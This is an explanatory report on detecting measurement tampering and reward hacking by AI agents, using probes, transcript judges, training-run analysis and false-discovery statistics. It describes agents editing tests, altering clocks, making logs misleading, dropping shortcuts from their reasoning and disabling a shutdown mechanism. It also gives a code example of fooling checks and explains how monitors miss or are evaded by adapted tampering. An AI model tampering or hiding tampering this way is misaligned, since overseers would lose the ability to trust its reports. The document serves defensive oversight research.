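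Only 22 of the 50 flagged prompts contained the trigger. Hahm and colleagues call the other 56 percent the false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of prompts without the trigger that were flagged, which was about 17 percent by their figures. They suggest that two clusters can also appear when no response is biased, because the reward model separates good responses from bad ones.

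The researchers also found that "can you" was the most common word pair in the flagged prompts, appearing 28 times. But "of the" appeared 27 times, so an investigator who didn't already know the trigger would have to check which phrases were more common than usual.

The test may also work less well against a subtler model. In another experiment, the biased responses were only slightly better than the others, but picking the highest-reward response out of 16 still raised the share of biased responses from 11 to 33 percent. Clusters this similar in quality would probably be harder to tell apart.

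## Can an AI's transcripts and internal states show what its measurements hide?

Transcripts and internal states can reveal tampering that leaves no trace in the readings, but neither is reliable enough to use alone. A transcript often shows exactly how an agent tampered, unless the agent left out the incriminating part. Detectors that use a model's internal activity have separated real successes from fake ones in simple experiments, but deception detectors tend to do much worse on kinds of deception absent from their training data.

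### What investigators of an AI can see

By the time an inspector reached the suspicious station in Xi'an in 2016, somebody had erased its security videos. An AI developer can keep a much fuller record. The transcript of a run can include every command the agent gave, every result it received, and often the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. If the agent edited a test file, the transcript shows the edit.

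Transcripts also let people search for a trick that nobody knew about when the runs took place. SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software, hosts logs of the runs that companies submit. NIST points out that when people discovered a loophole involving the software's version history, outsiders could use these logs to assess how much it had affected the rankings.

A record is useful only if the agent can't alter it. In OpenAI's July incident, some agents made the records of their commands misleading, so a developer should save transcripts on a machine that the agents can't reach.

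The developer can also record what happens inside the model. As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read so far. Investigators have no comparable record for a city official. But the numbers come without labels, so it is hard to find out which pattern in them, if any, corresponds to tampering.

### Real and fake positives

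In 2023 Roger and colleagues published some of the first experiments on using internal activity to detect measurement tampering. They built four datasets in which each case has a text describing some actions, several yes-or-no measurements of the outcome, and the ground truth. When every measurement indicates success, the case is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not. The detector has to tell the two apart without training on the ground truth for the difficult cases.

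The simplest dataset contains the programs about a diamond in a vault. A fake positive might look like this in simplified Python:

```
vault = Vault([Diamond()])
vault.insert(0, Rock(hardness=5))          # adds a rock as hard as the diamond
vault.max_shine = lambda: 5                # the shine check now always gives 5
Vault.__repr__ = lambda self: "[Diamond]"  # the description always lists a diamond
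vault.pop()                                # removes the last item, the diamond
```

All three checks pass, although only the rock is left. Without the second line, the vault would be empty, and the hardness check would fail while the other two passed. Disagreement like this suggests that somebody tried to tamper and did not finish.

Roger and colleagues divided the programs into a trusted set of 5,000 and an untrusted set of 20,000. The trusted programs use only 29 simple types of action that cannot fool the checks, so their measurements always match the truth. The untrusted programs also use another 76 types that are more complicated. Of the untrusted programs, 40 percent are real positives, 10 percent are fake positives, 35 percent fail all three checks and 15 percent have mixed results. In practice, a trusted set might come from an early stage of training, when an AI is still imitating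 people and its overseers can follow what it does.

### Three ways to train a detector

All three detectors start with a small language model trained to predict the measurements from the text of the program. The model probably has to represent tampering somewhere in its activations to predict that the description will list a diamond that is gone. A probe is a weighted sum of the activations, used to find that representation. Its weights are trained to best separate two groups of cases, and the detectors differ mainly in which groups they use.

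Probing for evidence of tampering trains a probe on cases where the measurements disagree. In the vault, disagreement is strong evidence of interference, so an investigator can label these cases as tampered without knowing where the diamond is. The probe learns to separate the 3,000 untrusted programs with mixed results from the 5,000 trusted programs. The investigator then applies it to the untrusted programs that passed every check. If successful tampering resembles failed tampering in the model's internal states, the probe will score the fake positives as likely tampering.

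Dirtiness probing trains a probe to distinguish the 2,500 trusted programs from the 10,000 untrusted ones, all of which passed every check. Most of the untrusted programs are real positives, and the labels don't identify the fakes. The method relies on the fakes being stranger than the real positives, which would make the probe more confident that they are untrusted. An honest but very unusual program could get a bad score for the same reason.

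Probing after concept erasure deals with an ambiguity in the trusted set. There, the checks all pass exactly when the diamond is present, so a probe trained to predict one may learn the other. The method therefore removes the information about the checks before it trains the probe:

1. Average the activations of the untrusted programs that passed every check, do the same for those that failed at least one, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction, *d*.
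2. Divide *d* by its length to get *n*, which has a length of 1.
3. Replace each program's activations *z* with *z* − (*z* · *n*)*n*, which removes the part of *z* that lies along *n*.
4. Using only trusted programs, train a probe to predict from what remains whether every check passed.

A toy model with two activations shows why this could work. Suppose the first activation is 1 if every check passes and the second is 1 if the diamond is there. A real positive is (1, 1), a fake positive is (1, 0), and a program that loses the diamond and fails the checks is (0, 0). With four real positives for every fake one, as in the vault data, *d* is (1, 0.8). After step 3, a real positive becomes about (−0.10, 0.12), a fake positive becomes about (0.39, −0.49), and the failure stays at (0, 0). A probe trained on the trusted programs to score real positives above failures will therefore score fake positives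 below both.

The real positives end up very close to the failures, though, so a little noise could hide the difference. With four fakes for every real positive, a real positive would become (−0.15, 0.77), about five times as far from a failure. This fits the results of Roger and colleagues, who varied the proportions and found that concept erasure beat the other two detectors when fake positives were common compared with real ones.

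### How well the detectors worked

The researchers compared the detectors with simple baselines, which train a model to predict whether every check will pass and treat less confident predictions as more suspicious. They scored each method by its AUROC, which here is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen real positive as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen fake one.

| Dataset | Ground truth | Measurements | Result |
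|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Shine, hardness and printed description | Evidence probe 0.93, dirtiness probe 0.91, concept erasure about 0.9 |
| Generated stories | Does the AI in the story make its target profit? | Three checks by an auditor, as predicted by GPT-4 | All three beat the baselines; the evidence probe did best |
| Text properties | Does a passage meet a given condition? | Three features of an edited version of the passage | The evidence and dirtiness probes beat the baselines |
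| Function correctness | Does a program always work? | Five to ten tests | None beat the baselines |

The paper is inconsistent about how good the vault results are. Its ceiling is a probe trained on the true answers. In discussing the vault, the researchers say that no method came close to this ceiling, but their summary table lists four that did, including one that retrains the whole model. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so the evidence probe was at most 0.07 below the ceiling. If the ceiling was 0.99, though, the evidence probe still ranked seven times as many pairs wrongly as the ceiling probe did.

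Even an AUROC of 0.93 can mean many false alarms. If the scores of real and fake positives follow bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that catches 95 percent of the fakes would also flag about a third of the real positives. Investigators can choose the threshold without knowing which positives are real. Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the mixed scores, aiming to miss 5 percent of the fakes, and missed 3.8 percent with the evidence probe and 3.5 percent with the dirtiness probe.

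The poor result on function correctness has a plausible explanation. One fake positive in that dataset is a program that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. But a program that passes some tests and fails others usually has an ordinary bug, so mixed results are not evidence of tampering. The small language models were also bad at predicting the tests, which left less useful information in their activations.

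Another weakness of the evidence probe is that it failed on a version of the stories with an added note stating whether the auditor's checks would disagree or reveal tampering. It had probably learned to recognise whether an auditor would notice something wrong, and an auditor would notice nothing if the tampering were perfect. Training a whole model to detect tampering, without first teaching it to predict the measurements, worked much better, and some versions reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. Retraining the whole model after it had learned to predict the measurements worked only about as well as the probe.

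The researchers wrote the vault tampering and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so no agent in these experiments was trying to get past a detector. An agent that earned rewards only when every measurement agreed would learn to avoid partial tampering, leaving few examples of it for the evidence probe. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write such examples, or that developers could train a copy of the model to tamper in a safe environment. If developers used the detector's score as part of the reward, training would favour whatever tampering the detector missed.

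### Do important tasks have enough measurements?

The approach assumes that, without tampering, the task succeeded if all the measurements are positive. For many important tasks, nobody may be able to build measurements that good. Several tests of a drug or a business plan could all be positive because of the same honest mistake, and a tampering detector would then have no tampering to find.

Roger and colleagues accept that some outcomes would be hard or expensive to measure in several robust ways, and that their approach covers only concrete results that appear quickly, but they argue that this is enough to oversee AI on many tasks. If an AI runs a power plant, for example, the most troubling failures include buying electricity instead of generating it and hacking the meters, and people could check for both soon afterwards. They concede that the approach would not help with research if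 people can recognise its value only after the whole problem is solved. Their argument works well for power plants, but it does not show that most important tasks are similar.

### From planted deception to monitors in daily use

Later work on detecting deception had trouble with unfamiliar cases. In an early study, Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave when they encountered a hidden trigger. A probe could detect when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99. The probe needed no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It learned from generic pairs of exchanges in which the model answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. But the researchers had planted the misbehaviour, and deception that arises on its own might not leave such a clear pattern.

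In another experiment, Anthropic got open models to lie in 12 settings and then trained them to classify whether they had lied. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Asking a larger model to judge, with no extra training, often worked better. A detector trained on cases where an agent edited test files might similarly miss an agent that slows a clock.

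In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey reports that Anthropic's researchers have made progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and that these tools are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. A translation is easier to investigate than a probe's score because a person can read it and check it against the agent's actions. But the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and it has found a complete account of how a model works difficult to achieve. For now, an alarm from such a monitor is a good reason to read the transcript, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that no tampering occurred.

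### Judges that read transcripts

Agents produce far more transcripts than people can read, so developers use other language models to look for cheating. These judges did very well on *EvilGenie*'s short programming problems, at least when Gabor and colleagues considered the hack unambiguous. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a much wider range of cases. It combined 11 public datasets into a common format and gave six inexpensive models 5,021 transcripts from six of those datasets. Each judge estimated the probability that a transcript contained reward hacking.

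The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962 and wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of the honest transcripts, while GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3 percent. Combining the sources inflated some judges' scores. If one dataset contains obvious cheating and another contains obviously honest work, a judge can rank cases well across the two without being able to rank them within either. When the researchers calculated the AUROC separately for each source and took the average, Qwen 3.5 Flash's score fell to 0.943.

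The judges' accuracy also depended on how the model cheated. The four strongest judges with results for every source were right in 98 to 100 percent of cases involving direct changes to reward or verification code, such as replacing a checking function with one that always passes. Their accuracy was only 54 to 72 percent when agents interfered with the surrounding software, for example by changing a time limit instead of fixing the code that had exceeded it. The lower figures are imprecise because they come from at most 43 cases.

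The same four judges also did worse on longer tasks. On the two datasets where agents used tools over many steps, they were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the others, and the share of cheating they caught was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that length may not be the cause, because these datasets also differ in other ways, such as the tasks and the kinds of cheating. But these transcripts are the most like the work that companies now give to agents. The researchers also left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A coding agent can easily produce more than that in a day, and judges could catch an even smaller share of cheating on the longest runs.

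Some deception involves no false statements. EleutherAI, a research group that took part in a competition to detect dishonest models, warns that agents on long tasks may mislead people by omitting facts or distorting a report's emphasis. For example, an agent could truthfully report that all 40 tests passed without mentioning that it had deleted ten others. A judge could find the deletion by reading the agent's commands, but not from the report alone.

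### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

A model's written reasoning can be the most incriminating part of a transcript, because models often describe a shortcut before they take it. But training can stop a model from describing a shortcut without stopping it from taking one. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which this happened by accident, because a penalty for taking shortcuts ended up applying to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

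The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent, while the number it openly discussed fell by 61 percent. Anyone who judged its honesty by its reasoning would have seen only the fall and thought that training had gone well. A monitor that caught exactly the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have caught 88.8 percent of all shortcuts before the change and 63.6 percent after it, though the monitor itself stayed the same.

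An admission in the model's reasoning is therefore still strong evidence that it took a shortcut, but the lack of one is weaker evidence of honesty than it appears. How much weaker depends on how the developer trained the model, which an outside investigator may not know. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Such penalties may teach a model to leave its shortcuts out of its reasoning, which would destroy evidence that the developer will need later.

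An agent can leave its reasons out of a transcript more easily than its actions, provided that separate software records the actions. Quan and colleagues found that removing the written reasoning from transcripts lowered the AUROC of one strong judge, Qwen Flash, only from 0.977 to 0.950. Removing it raised the AUROC of a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849, perhaps because the reasoning had distracted or persuaded that judge. The strong judge evidently found most of its evidence in the agents' actions. That might not hold for subtler tampering, where the same command could be innocent or dishonest depending on why the agent ran it.

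### Finding when the cheating began

Developers often save a model's outputs throughout training, so an investigator can use them to look for when it started to cheat. In the study of China's automated monitoring stations, the date to check for a jump was already known, but when a model learns to cheat gradually, the investigator has to find the date.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an AI agent to do this. To test it, they needed training runs in which they knew when the cheating had begun. They trained a small language model to follow instructions or answer health questions, with a second language model as the judge, and deliberately gave the judge a bias:

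reward = quality score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if an answer had a particular feature, such as praising itself, and 0 otherwise. Exploiting a biased judge is not measurement tampering, because the judge still works as built. But the set-up let the researchers track the quality score and the bonus separately. They dated the start of cheating to when the total reward had diverged from the quality score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

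The detection agent saw only the prompts, the answers, the total scores, the marking criteria and the training step at which the model wrote each answer, not the two parts of the reward. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what shortcut might explain the difference, and measured how often the shortcut appeared. It then narrowed down the period when the shortcut rapidly became more common by repeatedly halving the range of training steps it searched. The table shows the results of the best version.

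| Task | Feature the judge favoured | Step when cheating began | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 482 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions | Particular format | 301 | 383 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 86 |
| Health | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 75 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 454 |

The average error was 20 steps, and most of it came from the third run. The model adopted the favoured format slowly in that run, so reasonable definitions of the start ranged from step 301 to step 443, and the agent's estimate was within that range. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed the cheating entirely in three of the six runs. Self-praise in a single answer is not very suspicious, but it becomes suspicious when few early answers contain it and most later ones do.

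All six runs contained cheating, so they cannot show how often the agent would raise a false alarm when there was no cheating. Each run had only one planted bias, whereas a real judge may have many. A model that tampered with a sensor might not change its style, and the agent would then have to find the change in the model's commands.

An estimate of when the cheating began could also help with the detectors that Roger and colleagues developed, because earlier transcripts could serve as the trusted set. An investigator should stop well short of the estimated date, since the agent's estimate was late in four of the six runs, and a late date would put some of the cheating into the trusted set. This might leave few transcripts to use. Wang, Hao and colleagues found that cheating began sooner when the favoured feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, so the trusted set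 may be smallest for the shortcuts that most resemble good work.

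## How far can a statistical flag be trusted?

A flag from a single test is a reason to investigate an AI agent, but it rarely proves tampering. When tampering is rare, even a good test may flag mostly honest runs. Flags from two tests are much stronger evidence if the tests go wrong for different reasons. Even then, the flags show only that the readings are odd, and it takes other evidence to show that they are false or that the agent falsified them on purpose.

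### Why most flags can be false

Suppose an agent tampers in 2 percent of its runs, and a test catches 80 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. In 1,000 runs, the agent tampers in 20, and the test flags 16 of them. The test also flags 49 of the 980 honest runs. Only 16 of the 65 flagged runs, or about 25 percent, involve tampering.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the test, the odds that a run involves tampering are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A flag is 16 times as likely from a tampered run as from an honest one (80 percent against 5 percent), so it raises the odds to 16 to 49. A flag from a second test with the same error rates multiplies them by 16 again, to 256 to 49, which is a probability of 84 percent.

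The second multiplication is valid only if the tests' errors are independent. If the second test makes all the same errors as the first, it flags the same 65 runs and the probability of tampering stays at 25 percent. Most real pairs of tests fall between these two cases. For example, if the second test flags 90 percent of the tampered runs that the first one flagged and 40 percent of the honest ones, the probability rises to 42 percent for runs that both tests flag.

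Two tests are likely to share errors if they use the same data. Rounding can distort both a discontinuity test and a simple count of readings near the threshold, but it is unlikely to mislead someone who reads the agent's commands. A separate sensor is not always independent either. Fisman and colleagues found this problem where Chinese cities hired the firms that ran their monitors.

The table shows how the probability of tampering depends on how common it is, for tests with the same error rates.

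| Share of all runs with tampering | After passing one test | After one flag | After two independent flags |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8% | 0.2% | 11% | 67% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 25% | 84% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 64% | 97% |
| 50% | 17% | 94% | 99.6% |

The rates in the top and bottom rows are both realistic for cheating in general. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. If each model tampered with its sensors as often as it cheated in those tests, the same flag would be weak evidence against Astra and strong evidence against Grok.

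A developer who knows a test's error rates can estimate how common tampering is from the share of runs that the test flags:

share with tampering = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (power − false positive rate)

With 6.5 percent of runs flagged, the estimated share of runs with tampering is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2 percent. When tampering is rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change this estimate substantially. If the rate is really 6 percent instead of 5, the estimate drops to 0.7 percent.

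### Accuracy in a benchmark and accuracy in use

Published tests of detectors often contain far more bad behaviour than a developer would meet in practice. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) looked at 11 evaluations of tools that search agents' records for signs of an attack or other abnormal behaviour. Attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test cases. Hijacking, in which an agent follows instructions planted by an outsider, differs from measurement tampering, but for both, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common the behaviour is.

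One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. It caught 77 percent of hijacked runs and wrongly flagged 19 percent of the others. In the test set, where about half of the runs were hijacked, roughly 80 percent of its flags were correct. If only 2 percent of runs were hijacked, 7.6 percent of its flags would be correct, or about 12 false alarms for every correct flag.

The false positive rate also depends on which honest runs the detector is tested on. This detector wrongly flagged 12 percent of ordinary runs but 39 percent of deliberately difficult ones. When Abbasi and colleagues simulated unfamiliar tools by hiding every tool name that appeared in the training data, the false positive rate rose from 19 to 66 percent. A developer who gives an agent new tools should therefore measure the rate again.

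Better detectors have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model that judged agents' behaviour caught 95.4 percent of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of the rest. Rogue runs made up 8.1 percent of the test set, so about 60 percent of the judge's flags were correct. If 2 percent of runs were rogue, only 26 percent of its flags would be correct. A simpler detector in the same study caught 86 percent of rogue runs but also flagged 78 percent of the others. About 9 percent of its flags were correct, hardly better than the 8.1 percent expected from picking runs at random.

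False alarms take up reviewers' time. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) analyses a regulator that uses AI to find violations but has few people to review them, and concludes that the false positive rate then matters as much as how intensively the regulator looks for violations. Suppose a developer has 10,000 runs a day, with tampering in 200, and its staff can review 100. Each test flags 80 percent of the runs with tampering and 5 percent of the others. If the staff choose at random from the runs flagged by one test, they will find about 25 cases of tampering. If they choose at random from the runs flagged by two independent tests, they will find about 84. Requiring two flags lowers the share of tampering caught from 80 to 64 percent, but here the staff could not have reviewed all the extra cases anyway.

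### Testing many suspects at once

An investigator who tests enough honest suspects is almost certain to flag some of them. If all 111 cities in Ghanem and Zhang's study had been honest, their test would still have flagged about 5.6 on average, and the chance of at least one false flag would have been 99.7 percent. Luck can explain only a small part of the 61 flags they reported, but the total does not show which cities were wrongly flagged.

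One solution is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flags that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a simple way to do this. It uses each suspect's p-value, the probability that an honest suspect would produce a result at least as extreme by chance. To keep the false discovery rate to 5 percent among *m* suspects:

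1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the suspect at rank *i* a bar of 0.05 × *i* / *m*.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is no greater than its bar.
4. Flag that suspect and everyone ranked before it.

Suppose a developer compares an agent's readings with an independent sensor in ten long runs and calculates a p-value for each run.

| Run | p-value | Bar | Flagged? |
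|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| B | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| C | 0.016 | 0.015 | Yes |
| D | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| E | 0.031 | 0.025 | No |
| F | 0.042 | 0.030 | No |
| G | 0.20 | 0.035 | No |
| H | 0.41 | 0.040 | No |
| I | 0.66 | 0.045 | No |
| J | 0.87 | 0.050 | No |

An ordinary 5 percent test would flag six runs, A to F. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags four, A to D, because D is the last run to clear its bar. C narrowly misses its bar but is flagged because it ranks before D. An older and stricter method, the Bonferroni correction, compares every p-value with 0.05 / 10 and flags only A and B. It keeps the chance of any false flag below 5 percent, which makes sense if a flag leads straight to a penalty. Benjamini and Hochberg recommend their procedure for screening, where a few false leads are acceptable but too many would burden the people who follow them up.

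The 5 percent is an average over many screenings, so it doesn't guarantee anything about these four runs. If none of the ten runs involved tampering, every flag would be false, and the procedure would flag nothing in at least 95 percent of screenings.

When tampering is rare, a run needs a much smaller p-value to be flagged. Suppose 2 percent of a large number of runs involve tampering, and the test has 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. If the test results follow bell curves, the procedure will flag only runs with a p-value below about 0.00013, and it will catch about 12 percent of the tampered runs. The developer could restore 80 percent power by collecting about 2.6 times as many readings per run.

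### A screening of 1,359 pollution monitors

US rules typically let a pollution monitor miss up to a quarter of its required readings, so a local government could switch one off when it expects bad air. To look for this, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether each of 1,359 monitors recorded on fewer days around local pollution alerts, which governments base on their own forecasts.

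The p-values come from moving each monitor's alerts to random dates 5,000 times and counting how often the change in recording was at least as large as the real one. This placebo test doesn't assume that honest behaviour follows a standard curve. An investigator could test an AI agent the same way by shuffling which of its runs carried a reward.

At the 5 percent level, the test flagged about 159 monitors (11.7 percent), compared with about 68 expected by chance. After the researchers adjusted for the number of tests, about 71 monitors (5.2 percent) were still flagged.

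The monitor that prompted the study would probably not be among them. Its p-value was 0.014, and with 71 of 1,359 monitors flagged, the threshold is about 0.0026. The monitor, on a firehouse in Jersey City, stopped recording for 13 days in September 2013, around the time that officials caused huge traffic jams by closing lanes to a nearby bridge as political revenge. Because the traffic jams led people to suspect this monitor before anyone ran the test, it is fair to judge it alone at the ordinary 5 percent level, but the evidence that first aroused suspicion should not count again in the test.

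Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60 percent of the flagged monitors. Mu and colleagues take this as a sign of local government influence, which is plausible, but monitors in one city may also share power cuts and staff shortages. Benjamini and Hochberg's proof assumes independence only among the results of honest suspects, so tampering that spreads through a team of AI agents would not invalidate the procedure. A faulty clock shared by a hundred honest runs could invalidate it, because it might produce a hundred false flags at once.

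### From odd data to a guilty agent

When Mu and colleagues showed their results to officials at the Environmental Protection Agency, the officials suggested that local agencies might simply be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for an approaching spell of bad air. The officials agreed that it was worth telling the agencies that their data looked "different", but not that the agencies had necessarily done anything "wrong".

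A p-value can show at most that the data are odd, and only if the investigator has a good model of honest data. Placebo tests help check the model. So does repeating the test on new runs, because a pattern that arose by luck should disappear.

An investigator needs other evidence of what happened to show that the data are wrong. Mu and colleagues estimated the missing readings from other monitors within 20 miles. At the flagged monitors, particle pollution was high more often on the missing days than on the recorded ones, and about 23 percent of the missing days would have exceeded the level of the annual limit. They found no such difference at the unflagged monitors. Only 39 percent of the missing readings could be estimated, because the rest had no other monitor close enough, but this is still good evidence that the flagged records made the air look cleaner than it was. The records would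 have had this bias even if every shutdown had been for maintenance.

Wrong readings can have causes other than the agent:

- A broken sensor should give wrong readings whichever agent uses it, and whether or not a reward is at stake. The investigator can replace the sensor or let a different agent use it.
- Drift is a slow change in a sensor's calibration. It should continue at the same pace when the reward changes, and a reference instrument will reveal it.
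- Selection occurs when the recorded runs differ from the rest. If a system saves only completed runs, for example, and hard tasks often crash, the average score will be too high without anybody having altered a score. A full list of the runs that started will show what is missing.

Courts face a similar problem when they try nurses and doctors for murdering patients. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) point out in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* that most murder trials begin with a known killing, but in these cases it may be uncertain whether there was a crime at all. One of their examples is Jane Bolding, an American nurse who stood trial in 1988. She had been the primary nurse during 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had had more than five in a comparable period. An epidemiologist testified that the odds of this happening by chance were about one in 100 trillion.

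The figure is the probability of so many cardiac arrests if Bolding's patients had faced the same risk as everyone else's, though it is easily mistaken for the probability that Bolding was innocent. It makes luck an implausible explanation but doesn't rule out others, such as sicker patients. The judge acquitted Bolding, finding that the prosecution had at most placed the nurse at the scene.

Sensor readings may be odd whenever a particular AI agent is running, even if the agent didn't cause it. For example, a developer might give its strongest agent the hardest tasks, or always run it on the same faulty machine. Assigning agents to tasks and machines at random would show whether the odd readings follow the agent, the task or the machine. Transcripts, if there are any, may show directly that the agent changed something.

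Green and colleagues also warn that investigators who already suspect someone tend to interpret ambiguous evidence as guilt. They recommend temporarily withholding information that could bias the people who assess the evidence. A developer could give reviewers a mixture of flagged and unflagged transcripts without revealing which are which. This would also help find tampering that the test missed. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a project in which one detector gave a dramatic false signal and another gave no signal while a model responded openly to a harmful situation. The researchers discovered both errors only when they read the transcripts.

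### Did the agent mean to do it?

An agent can falsify a reading because it has misunderstood its task. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigating such cases, argues that worrying behaviour alone does not show that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* gives an example from work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in which models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, even when their instructions forbade it. The models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, and the behaviour, which had looked like self-preservation, disappeared when the researchers made the priority clear.

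The best way to find the cause is to change one thing and run the task again. In an experiment in *Why did my model do that*, the model Kimi K2.5 reported wrongdoing in 65 percent of runs after it came across a document about surveillance. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the rate fell to zero, so the material had triggered the reports.

An investigator can treat tampering the same way. Suppose an agent alters the clock in 40 of 100 runs when its reward depends on speed. If it still does so in 38 of 100 runs when speed doesn't affect its reward, it probably has some other reason, such as a habit of replacing slow system functions. If the number falls to 2, the reward is almost certainly the cause. The investigator can also tell the agent explicitly not to change the clock. An agent that had misunderstood should then stop, so if the tampering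 continues, misunderstanding is a much less likely explanation.

A developer should discard a false score whatever the agent's reasons were, but those reasons matter when deciding how to prevent another one. If the agent misunderstood its instructions, clearer ones may be enough. An agent that knowingly falsifies readings for reward may do it again wherever it expects not to be caught.

### When the agent adapts to the test

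A test's power is measured on particular agents and can fall when the agents change. Abbasi and colleagues found that their detector caught 77 percent of hijacked runs, but only 3 percent after they altered a single feature under an attacker's control. They did not check whether the altered attacks would still have worked. An agent might not need to know how a test works, since the polluters in Zou's study could respond to the monitors just by following a published calendar.

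Using a test as a training signal can lead an agent to evade it, even if the agent knows nothing about the test, because a penalty for flags also favours tampering that the test misses. When Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, the penalty had this effect on shortcuts.

Such training can appear to reduce tampering when it has not. Suppose the agent in the first example still tampers in 2 percent of runs afterward, but the test now catches only 20 percent of those runs. The share of all runs that it flags falls from 6.5 to 5.3 percent. A developer who assumes the test still catches 80 percent of tampering runs will calculate that tampering has fallen from 2 to 0.4 percent of runs. Among runs that pass the test, 1.7 percent involve tampering, close to the 2 percent rate among all runs, so a pass is now almost no evidence that the agent did not tamper.

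Developers can guard against this with a second test that stays secret and, like Hu and colleagues' strict evaluator, plays no part in training. Even the secret test loses value if the developer keeps retraining until a model passes, because that selects for models whose tampering the test misses. Secrecy also matters for audits. Gans and Holden show that rare random audits deter tampering only if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent cannot learn in advance which runs will be audited.

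No analysis of the readings can detect tampering that makes every sensor behave exactly as it would after honest work. If honest and false readings follow the same distribution, including the relationships between sensors, a test that flags 5 percent of honest runs will also flag 5 percent of tampered ones. More readings won't help, so the investigator needs a record the agent has not falsified.

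Such perfect tampering is hard to achieve when there are many independent records. Suppose an agent that cools a data centre reports a false saving in electricity. To keep the records consistent, it would also have to falsify the electricity company's meter, the temperature of the cooling water, the chillers' operating hours and the servers' power logs, because these are all physically related. If it had an independent 70 percent chance of convincingly altering each record, it would succeed with all four only 24 percent of the time, and with ten records only 3 percent. It would also have to anticipate records that don't exist yet, such as next month's bill.

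Calculating a consistent set of false figures would be tedious for a city official but may be easy for an AI agent. Getting access to every place where the true figures are stored is harder. Ten records offer little protection if one password opens them all, so a developer should keep them on separate systems controlled by different people.
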